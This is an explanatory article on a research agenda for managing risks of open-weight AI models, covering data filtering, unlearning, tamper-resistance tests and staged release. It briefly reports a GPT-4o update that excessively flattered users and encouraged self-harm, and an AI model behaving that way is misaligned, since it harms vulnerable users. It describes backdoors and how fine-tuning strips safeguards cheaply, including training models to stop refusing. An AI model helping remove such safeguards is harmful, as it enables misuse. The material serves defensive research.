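# Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management: the 2025 research agenda of Stephen Casper and coauthors

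## What does the agenda cover, and why do public weights need research of their own?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and change. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of such models. The paper is a research agenda, and its only new data come from a survey of what developers disclose about their safeguards. For each problem, it summarizes earlier work and the remaining questions.

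Stephen Casper, the first author, works at MIT. The 21 coauthors come from universities such as Stanford, Princeton and Oxford, from nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, and from Hugging Face, which hosts and distributes many open models. Four of them belong to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. FAR.AI dates the paper 30 September 2025, and Casper announced it that November. The peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in March 2026, and a copy appeared on the preprint server arXiv in August 2026.

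The weights of a language model are billions of numbers that determine what output it produces for a given input. Developers set them in stages. In pretraining, the model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict text from a corpus of trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words). Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, which can teach the model to follow instructions or decline dangerous requests. Developers can also add filters, separate programs that inspect users' requests and the model's answers and can block either. A company that keeps its weights private offers the model through an API, an interface to its own servers, so every request has to pass the filters. Someone who has downloaded the weights runs the model on their own machine and can choose whether to use filters.

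### Why released weights are harder to manage

Casper and colleagues give six reasons why open-weight models need research of their own. The simplest is that a developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but users can easily switch it off. Such a filter may still be worth publishing. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists accidental harm, unsophisticated misuse and the needs of companies building products as cases where a removable filter helps.

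Safeguards inside the weights take more work to remove. Tampering means changing a model's weights, or the internal activations it computes while running, in a way that weakens its safety. Researchers have mostly studied one form, adversarial fine-tuning, in which someone trains a released model further to restore or add harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning with no bad intent can weaken safeguards too. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an API, and several of the attacks that the paper cites used such services. With open weights, though, an attacker can change the model without going through a company. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted some 7,000 models on Hugging Face that their makers had explicitly fine-tuned to have no safeguards. Searching the site for "uncensored" or "abliterated" brings them up.

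The paper concedes that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a defence can only make the process more laborious. Researchers therefore talk about tamper resistance, meaning how much data, computation or effort successful tampering takes, and seldom about prevention.

Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible, whereas a developer can withdraw an update to a closed model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Later that year, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and it soon had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but every existing copy would have kept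 working. UK AISI expects that taking down a model's download page would slow its spread, although it could not reverse it.

A developer that releases a model's weights also can't watch what people do with their copies. A company that offers its model through an API can check who its customers are, look for misuse in the traffic and close accounts. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse imagery, as saying that offenders prefer open image models because these run offline on their own devices, where almost nobody can moderate or detect what they do.

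The last two reasons concern what outsiders can find out. A closed model usually comes from one company or a few that coordinate, whereas an open model has often passed through many groups in several countries, with one pretraining it, another fine-tuning it and a third redistributing a changed copy. Any of them can insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and it is then hard to establish who is responsible for the harm. Because the work is so dispersed, researchers also know little about how far a model has spread and what people use it for, so they can't weigh its harms against its benefits or tell where an intervention would do most good.

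Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open models add to what closed models would pose anyway.

### What open weights are good for

Anyone who holds a copy of a model's weights controls that copy. This control defeats the safeguards, but it also provides most of what people value in open models. Researchers with the weights can study a model's internals and modify it without asking its developer. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, independent groups could do safety research on a system close to the frontier. Casper and colleagues put equal stress on the dispersal of power. They write that keeping some models closed might hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power. In the talk, Casper said it is hard to overstate the benefits of open research and dispersed power.

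Ordinary users have more practical reasons. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* mentions that they can host a model privately, without sending data to the provider, and can depend on it because the provider cannot change or retire it. This second benefit exists because a release cannot be reversed. Open models can also cost less. On cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time, the institute paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic, and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek's open V4-Pro. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), an advocate's report, gives examples from places that commercial developers tend to overlook: a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model small enough to run on a phone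 without a signal.

Casper and colleagues expect a good future with AI to include both open-weight and closed-weight models. They present safeguards partly as a way to protect openness, because a serious harm traced to an open model could provoke a backlash that deprives everyone of the benefits of open models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The urgency of the research depends on how capable open models are. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, have tended to appear first in closed models, which have filters and monitoring. The delay before an open model matches them gives everyone else time to prepare. Casper and colleagues put this delay at 6 to 12 months, based on estimates from 2024 and 2025, but that figure is now too high for general capability.

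In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models were three months behind closed ones on average, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks. On the same index, the average lag was four months from January to May 2026. The newest estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), uses a different index and measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the scores of today's best open models. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the leading American one, Amazon Ergo. Laboratories may have reached those scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer.

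An average over many skills is a poor guide to any one hazard, and hacking is the hazard that has been measured best. In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The institute used two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each aimed at a specific skill such as reverse engineering, the open model GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated corporate network, where a model has to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute gives the second result less weight because it has few such networks. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the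 open models, since it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

Later measurements of cyber capabilities fall in or near the same range. In October 2026, Barry applied an Epoch AI index of cyber skills to GLM-5.3, the successor model, and reported the result in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it five months earlier. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and their comparison rests on a shared ability, which is a looser standard than a matching score.

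Different tests can give quite different lags for the same model. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to UK AISI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. On UK AISI's short cyber tasks, the same model was five months behind. A reasonable estimate from all these numbers is three to eight months for the strongest open models, and four to seven months for cyber. None of the estimates isolates biology, where data filtering has had its clearest successes.

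### What the agenda includes and leaves out

Four earlier overviews had already surveyed ways to manage these risks. Elizabeth Seger, a coauthor of the agenda, wrote one of them, and the others came from Srikumar and colleagues, François and colleagues, and UK AISI. The agenda's five categories were not new. According to a comparison by Casper and colleagues, three of the overviews cover all five, and François and colleagues cover the first two. The overviews are also broader than the agenda, which is limited to open technical problems. UK AISI's, for instance, covers safeguards built into the model, removable filters, and procedures such as audits and customer checks.

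The agenda covers safeguards that use methods from machine-learning research and apply to open-weight releases without being trivial to disable. An output filter meets the first condition but not the second, because users can run the model without it. Data filtering, which removes text or images on a hazardous subject before training begins, meets both. The downloaded model never learned the material, so there is no component to switch off, and an attacker would have to teach the model the subject.

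The first condition rules out acceptable-use policies, know-your-customer checks, incident reporting and government regulation. The second rules out ordinary safety fine-tuning but allows fine-tuning designed to resist tampering, so whether a technique is in scope can depend on how robust it is. Casper and colleagues say that being outside the scope does not make a measure less important.

Sixteen problems remain, in an order that follows the life of a model.

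| Category | Open problem |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | 1. For which kinds of harm does filtering work, and for which does it fail? |
| | 2. How can filtering keep up with more languages, more media, and larger datasets and models? |
| | 3. How do a model's abilities arise from its training data, and can harmless data produce dangerous ones? |
| Tamper-resistant training and unlearning | 4. How can developers make a model lose dangerous knowledge so that tampering does not bring it back? |
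| | 5. How can they give a model false beliefs about hazardous procedures without damaging the rest of its knowledge? |
| | 6. Can a model resist looking up harmful information that it does not itself contain? |
| Tampering evaluations | 7. What would a rigorous common framework for these tests look like? |
| | 8. Which modifications should testers try when they estimate the worst case? |
| | 9. How can researchers find the attacks and defences that matter without trying every combination? |
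| | 10. How can anyone evaluate thousands of published models? |
| Staged deployment | 11. If a developer releases part of a model and keeps the rest on a server, how easily can attackers reconstruct the hidden part? |
| | 12. How can such split models become fast and cheap enough to compete? |
| | 13. Can locking a model to particular hardware, or encrypting it so that it runs only on inputs the developer has encrypted, work in practice? |
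| Model provenance | 14. How can a watermark in a model survive common modifications without side effects? |
| | 15. Which algorithms can work out, across a whole platform, which model descends from which? |
| | 16. Can developers prove cryptographically how they trained a model, at a bearable cost? |

Staged deployment fits the scope test least well. A user who holds half a model, or an encrypted one, cannot run it independently, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is not an open-weight release in the usual sense. They include these methods as steps toward such a release, during which a developer can still observe how people use the model and change course. Problems 1 to 6 concern an earlier stage, when the developer can still change what knowledge the model contains and how robust its safeguards are.

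## Can a model be trained to resist harmful modification?

Developers can already make tampering slower. The best methods force an attacker to do at least ten times as much fine-tuning, but where researchers have worked out the cost of an attack on these methods, the computation came to less than $100. Of the first six problems Casper and colleagues list, three are about training data and three are about training methods.

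### How data filtering works

No one has found a reliable way to remove a fact from a trained model, so harmful material has to be filtered out of the data before pretraining. A corpus holds hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read or for a large language model to check at a reasonable price. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues combined a crude, cheap filter with a more careful one to filter text on biology that could be relevant to weapons.

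The crude filter is a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms. A language model extracted terms from about 15,000 papers on the hazardous subjects, and the researchers kept those that are much rarer in ordinary biology. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of the listed terms and went straight into the training set. The rest went to a classifier, a small language model trained on some 198,000 labelled examples to score how likely a text is to be hazardous. The researchers dropped documents that scored above a chosen threshold.

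The developer then has to train a new model from scratch on the remaining data, because filtering can't be applied to an existing model. This makes mistakes expensive, and Casper and colleagues point out that developers may discover a poor filter only at the end of a long training run.

A filter's quality depends on its recall, the share of hazardous documents it catches, and its precision, the share of removed documents that were hazardous. The blocklist alone had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% to 58%, depending on the test set, so around half of what it flagged was harmless. Adding the classifier keeps many of those harmless documents but takes more computation and lets a few more hazardous ones through. Building and running the whole pipeline still took only 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little,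 so they set the classifier to reject anything that scored above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What Deep Ignorance found

The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. They tested them on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while guessing at random scores 25%, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

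On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the two main filtered models scored 34% and 35%. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered models scored between 24% and 27%, which is about chance. Filtering barely reduced general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad academic test, the unfiltered model scored 44.9% and the filtered models scored 43.2% and 44.8%.

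They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers from the hazardous domain for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. (A step is one update of the weights, based on a batch of examples.) The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected after training. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading post-training defence, but it did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

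These were small models without chat training, and they were weaker than other open models of their size. Multiple-choice questions measure factual recall, which is only part of what a person would need to cause harm.

### What the resistance costs an attacker

Casper and colleagues raise an awkward objection to results like this one: thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A short calculation, made for this reference and not taken from either paper, suggests that they are right about the money. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the attack on the filtered models needed

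6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A modern data-centre GPU manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice and would finish in roughly nine hours, which would cost about $35 to $45 at $4 to $5 an hour. The original training took more than 15,000 GPU-hours. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated a cost of about $50 from the running times that O'Brien and colleagues reported. Training a model a hundred times larger on the same number of tokens would cost a few thousand dollars.

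O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computation is cheap but reply that good training data may be the real bottleneck. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. From this, O'Brien and colleagues infer that a suitable dataset might take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time, and that truly dangerous material would be even harder to assemble.

This reply is plausible, but how strong it is depends on the subject. The papers used in the attack came from PubMed, a public database, and most of the protein sequences that Maiwald and colleagues needed were public too. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which the contents of the fine-tuning data made a large difference to an attack. O'Brien and colleagues admit that the effort needed to build an effective dangerous dataset is poorly understood. Only one attacker has to build it, since whoever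 restores the missing knowledge can upload the altered model for everyone else. Filtering looks like a real obstacle to people without expertise, as long as no expert has published a restored copy.

### Where filtering works and where it fails

Problem 1 is to determine which kinds of harm filtering can prevent. Anthropic filtered pretraining data about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with modest effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported that accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the model lost 2.9 of its 8.7 points above chance, which is the "33% relative" reduction in the paper's summary. Tests of prose, code and general knowledge showed no significant loss. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the harmful knowledge.

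A classifier that does well on synthetic tests may still be a poor filter for real pretraining data. In the team's comparison of classifiers, a large model prompted with a description of harmful content did best on synthetic test documents. But when the team added it as a second check on real pretraining data, the resulting model did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained with no filtering.

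Other results conflict more sharply. OpenAI found that filtering training data had little effect on its gpt-oss models. Casper and colleagues infer from the evidence that filtering out an entire field of science or engineering tends to give durable protection, but filtering out a niche topic or a propensity such as toxicity does not. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to prompt into giving harmful answers than models trained with it.

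O'Brien and colleagues explain this by suggesting that precise technical knowledge comes from a small part of the corpus, so removing that part removes the knowledge. They suggest that being rude or complying with a bad request takes no special knowledge, and that a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise it. This fits the results so far but remains a hypothesis, and it gives little guidance on hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

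Maiwald and colleagues advanced problem 1 in October 2026 by testing filtering on protein language models. These models learn from amino acid sequences, and biologists use them to predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with different sets of viral proteins removed from the data. Performance dropped on viral proteins but hardly changed on others, and the drop was larger in larger models. Narrow filters also worked, mostly affecting the virus families they removed, which is some evidence against the idea that only broad filtering succeeds.

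However, the damage was very uneven. One family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 78% of the largest model's loss in predicting viral sequences, so a good average can hide weak protection against the viruses that matter most. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences also undid the protection in the 3-billion-parameter model for only $47 to $79. That cost rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models.

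### Finer filters, and what slips through them

The most useful result on problem 2, how filtering can keep up with growing datasets and models, came in January 2026. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. A news story with two sentences about a disease can then stay in the corpus without those sentences. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

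At the largest size, the model trained with finer filtering was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. For filtering whole documents, the equivalent reduction was about 30 times. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. Finer filtering also did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology, the neighbouring subject that the researchers wanted to keep.

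Labelling errors badly weakened the filter, and even a small increase in the error rate mattered. Rathi and Radford found that a developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively and training a larger model, which learns enough from the remaining text. They also addressed a concern about control by showing that a model ignorant of medicine could still learn to decline medical questions. It did so twice as often as the unfiltered model after the same training. The model whose training data was filtered by whole documents learned this poorly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

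The experiments leave much of problem 2 open. Both *Deep Ignorance* and the token-level study used mainly English text, and neither covered images or video. Rathi and Radford also warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses.

That possibility leads to problem 3, whether harmless data can produce dangerous abilities. Some evidence suggests it can. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. In the protein study, a closer parallel, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model only on mutation data from non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. Its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the gap that filtering had created, and 33% on a separate set of viral tests. Casper and colleagues want to know how much harmless data this takes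 and how it changes with scale, and no theory yet predicts either.

### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering doesn't help a developer whose model is already trained. The alternative is unlearning, and problem 4 is how to make it last. Most methods train on two sets of text, one to forget and one to retain. Circuit breaking, for example, changes the model so that hazardous text produces activations unrelated to the original ones, while harmless text produces the same activations as before. RMU, another common method, pushes the activations for hazardous text toward a random direction.

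Such methods can make a model look ignorant on ordinary tests, but they usually suppress the underlying knowledge without removing it, so a little fine-tuning can bring it back. Casper and colleagues report that papers proposing defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, even the best last only several hundred steps, and many fail within dozens. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the first figure counts examples and the second counts training steps. With 16 examples in each step, 300 steps amount to 4,800 examples. Still, defences that withstand their developers' attacks have repeatedly failed against other researchers' attacks, and those that last longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge.

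One approach is to simulate malicious fine-tuning during training. The developer sees how the simulated attack changes the weights, then trains the model to behave safely despite that change. Simulating long attacks takes a lot of compute, so earlier methods mostly used short ones. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) introduced PATCHER, a method that simulates an attack of several hundred steps and reuses the resulting weight change for many rounds of defence.

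The researchers then attacked a 1.5-billion-parameter model protected by PATCHER for 2,000 steps. It gave harmful answers to 18.2% of the requests in one benchmark, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training. TAR, an older defence that also simulates attacks during training, did worse than ordinary safety training, at 91.2%. PATCHER's advantage shrank when the attack used unfamiliar data. With one such dataset, the rates were 71.4% for PATCHER and 76.1% for ordinary safety training. PATCHER also became less effective as the attacker's dataset grew. It makes refusals last longer but does not remove knowledge from the model, so it makes progress on only part of problem 4.

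### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Casper and colleagues suggested that defences might hold better if developers applied them during pretraining. In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi tested this in *DETER*, again using medicine as the stand-in. They filtered out the most medical 20% of the corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in reverse on some of the removed documents, adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting them.

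They measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed before the model could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
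| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

At 1 billion parameters, overcoming DETER took over 20 times as many tokens as overcoming filtering alone, and this advantage grew with every increase in model size. DETER reduced general ability only slightly, though the model became somewhat worse at biology. This is the year's most encouraging result on problem 4.

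Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the barrier is still very low in absolute terms. By the same calculation as before, fine-tuning a model of this size on 2.09 million tokens would take one GPU about half a minute. Every method in the table failed during the attacks they ran.

The token counts from this study and *Deep Ignorance* can't be compared directly. Filtering alone failed after 0.1 million tokens here, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 300 million, but the studies used different models, subjects, filters and measures. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicts medical papers, and a model can probably learn their vocabulary and style well before it learns enough facts to answer exam questions. On medical questions, the DETER model still scored below the filtered one at the end of a much longer attack. Only the ratios within each study are much use for judging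 which defence is better.

### False beliefs and looking things up

Another approach, covered in Problem 5, is to teach the model something false about a hazardous procedure so that its help would not work. Developers can do this by editing particular weights or by fine-tuning on invented documents. Casper and colleagues write that the false belief may not carry over to differently worded questions, that it may disturb related true beliefs, and that the methods are hard to apply to a large body of knowledge.

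O'Brien and colleagues tried this without success. They had a language model rewrite their hazardous biology papers with errors, subtle in one version and glaring in another, and mixed the results into the last phase of training. Under attack, the models learned the real material slightly more slowly, but they often scored higher on the hazardous questions than models whose training data had only been filtered. The researchers suspect that the fake papers made the models more familiar with biology in general. They had also altered each paper separately, so the errors did not form a consistent false account. None of the 2026 studies described above takes this problem further.

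Problem 6 concerns the main weakness of filtering: a model that lacks some knowledge can still use it when a search tool or a user supplies the text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the text. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts filtering among the most durable defences but advises developers not to rely on it alone, partly because of this weakness.

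It is hard to say how much this weakness matters. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right document could simply read it, in which case the model adds little. Their questions were also meant to be trivial for a layperson with the abstract at hand, so the test shows that filtered models can use a text they are given, but it did not measure whether they can find good sources or combine them. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and unfiltered models may likewise search better than filtered ones. Casper and colleagues knew of no study that had compared the two with search tools on long, realistic tasks.

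## Can risks be measured before release and models traced afterwards?

Developers can learn a lot about a model's risks by attacking it before release, but only about risks from the attacks they think to try. Once the weights are public, the methods for tracing copies work on single pairs of models but fail across a whole platform. Problems 7 to 16 of the agenda cover these two tasks and the stage between them, in which developers widen access step by step.

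### Testing the model an attacker would have

Developers who publish safety results for an open model have usually reported how often it refuses dangerous requests. Refusal rates describe only the model as released, and they can miss a lot, as tests of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b show. One biology test asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, and the copy outscored the experts. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a rigorous assessment has to include the changes a malicious user could feasibly make.

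Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens the behavior that scores well. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests nearly eliminated refusals without reducing its general abilities. For biology, they also gave gpt-oss a web browser and trained it on public and private question sets and on laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors planted by another OpenAI model. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

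The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

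The hacking run produced no gain beyond the margin of error on professional-level challenges, and in simulated networks every model scored zero unless it got hints. Most of the failures had little to do with hacking knowledge. For instance, the model wasted time on slow commands or gave up too early on a promising approach. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either field, and the study contributed to the decision to release it. Open models have become much better at hacking since August 2025, so the result can't be used to judge current ones.

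The estimate could be too low. Wallace and colleagues had small training sets and simple tools, and they did not try giving the model the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its pretraining data. They acknowledge that doing so might have raised its abilities further, and O'Brien and colleagues did something similar when they attacked their own filtered models. The weights also stay public, so an attacker can apply any better method invented later.

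The comparison with other open models has the opposite bias, because OpenAI did not fine-tune DeepSeek's R1 or the others. It therefore underestimated what an attacker could get from them and made gpt-oss look further ahead than it was. Wallace and colleagues also point out a weakness in judging a model by how much risk it adds to what is already available. A series of releases could bring open models to a dangerous level even if each one adds only a little risk.

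### What OpenAI learned about filtering

Casper and colleagues cite a finding from the same study as evidence against data filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining to about half their size, but had not done so for o4-mini, a closed model that does about equally well on general tests. After both models were trained in the same way not to refuse requests, they also did about equally well in biology, so the cut had no clear effect.

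This is weaker evidence against filtering than it may seem, because a model that sees half of a dataset can still learn most of what is in it. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed every document that their filter flagged. OpenAI also used a filter for weapons-related text, carried over from GPT-4o, but the comparison with o4-mini doesn't isolate that filter's effect. More hopefully, Wallace and colleagues suggest that if halving the biology data did so little, an attacker may gain little by training gpt-oss on more of it.

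### A common test for tampering

OpenAI kept the modified weights and most details of its method private, so other developers can't repeat the study on their own models. Problem 7 is to create a common framework that anyone can use. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Casper, built one called *TamperBench* as public software. They released it in February and presented it at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August.

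They tested 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Eight are forms of fine-tuning, some with harmless data and some with data chosen to break the model's safeguards. The ninth disturbs the model's internal activations while it runs. A fine-tuning attack can fail just because the attacker chose a poor setting, such as updates that are too large, so they ran each attack on each model 40 times with different settings and kept the most harmful result. An automatic grader scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

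The team rejected any result that lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10%. Without this limit, the search can select a badly damaged model. For Qwen3-8B, the setting with the highest harmfulness score cut accuracy on the test from 59% to 18%, and such a model would probably be of little use to an attacker.

Even with the cap, all 21 models reached a worst-case score above 0.74. The most effective attack, which trains a model on requests that set its other goals against its safety training, produced the highest score on 14 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights on harmful data averaged 0.82, so an attacker gains little from the more sophisticated method. In preliminary runs, models of 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as smaller models from the same families.

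Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B with a published defence already applied. TAR, the defence that did badly in the PATCHER study, lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any tampering, TAR had cut the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from about 45% to 18%. CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, preserved the model's accuracy and gave some protection against harmless fine-tuning. The average score after such fine-tuning was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. Against malicious attacks, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL. FAR.AI's summary and the final paper differ on how well the best defence did. In the final paper, no defence withstands the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

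Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps and with only 2% harmful examples in the data. Booster, another defence, lowered Qwen3-8B's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 after the team tuned its settings. When they repeated the attack at full strength, every defended model in that experiment scored at least 0.82. Such a defence may still be useful against accidents, since a company that fine-tunes a model for its own purposes may have a few harmful examples in its data.

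All these results concern refusals. The software can test models that lack hazardous knowledge, but Hossain and colleagues did not use it that way, so their scores provide no evidence about the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. A high score shows only that a model doesn't refuse and sounds convincing. OpenAI's study comes closer to measuring danger because it tested what a model that doesn't refuse could do.

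### What the tests still leave out

Problem 8 is deciding which modifications a tester should try. Casper and colleagues list several that can weaken safeguards but that researchers had not yet tried against tamper-resistant models. They include pruning (deleting some of the weights), quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory), merging (combining the weights of several models) and distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an old one). TamperBench's nine attacks include none of these. Some modifications also make a model more capable. A little fine-tuning combined with longer reasoning has raised models well above their advertised performance, and nobody knows how much unused ability open models have.

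Problem 9 is that trying every attack is too expensive. The main TamperBench experiment took 21 × 9 × 40 = 7,560 trials, all on fairly small models, and researchers have no general way of telling which trials were redundant. Several attacks had average scores within a few hundredths of one another, so a tester with little money could probably run two or three of them on an undefended model and come close to the worst case. That shortcut is riskier for a defended model, because a defence that stops one attack often fails against another.

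Testing a whole platform, the subject of problem 10, would take even more work. At 360 trials per model, a thousand models would need 360,000 trials. The models also differ in architecture, and people upload new ones all the time. Hugging Face already struggles to find and remove models that break its content rules, which is a much simpler task. Casper and colleagues suggest combining evaluation with methods for tracing models. If a platform knew which of its models were near-copies, it could test a few from each family, but it would miss any untested copy in which someone had made a small but dangerous change.

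### Releasing a model in stages

Even the best tests will miss some of the things people do with a model, which is the reason for releasing it in stages. The agenda calls for technical ways to give users more access than an API provides but less than the full weights.

One of these is split deployment, in which the user downloads some of the model's layers and the developer keeps the others on a server. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes them to the next, so the downloaded part can't produce text alone. Problem 11 concerns the risk that a user will replace the missing part, either by working out its weights or by training a substitute that imitates it. Attackers can reconstruct the hidden part easily when it is small, but researchers don't understand well how the effort required depends on the size of the model, the share the developer withholds and where the developer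 splits the model. Most research on split models has had other aims, such as running large models on small devices or keeping users' inputs private from the developer.

Split models are also slow. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token requires a round trip to the server. If each round trip takes 50 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer is delayed by 50 seconds. Problem 12 is to reduce this delay by sending fewer or smaller messages, but some overhead will remain. Split models must therefore compete with closed models, which avoid the repeated trips, and with open models, which give users all the weights.

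Casper and colleagues expect the two methods in problem 13 to serve niche uses at best. Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure hardware, which certifies that the model may run there. Smaller developers may not be able to afford this specialised equipment. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A developer could publish an encrypted model but keep the ability to encrypt inputs to itself, so every request would still go through the developer's API. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many.

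Companies' staged releases are simpler. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Mira Murati, who worked at OpenAI then, now runs Thinking Machines. The company released the weights of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. It held back the weights of a smaller model until it had finished testing, and published them two weeks later.

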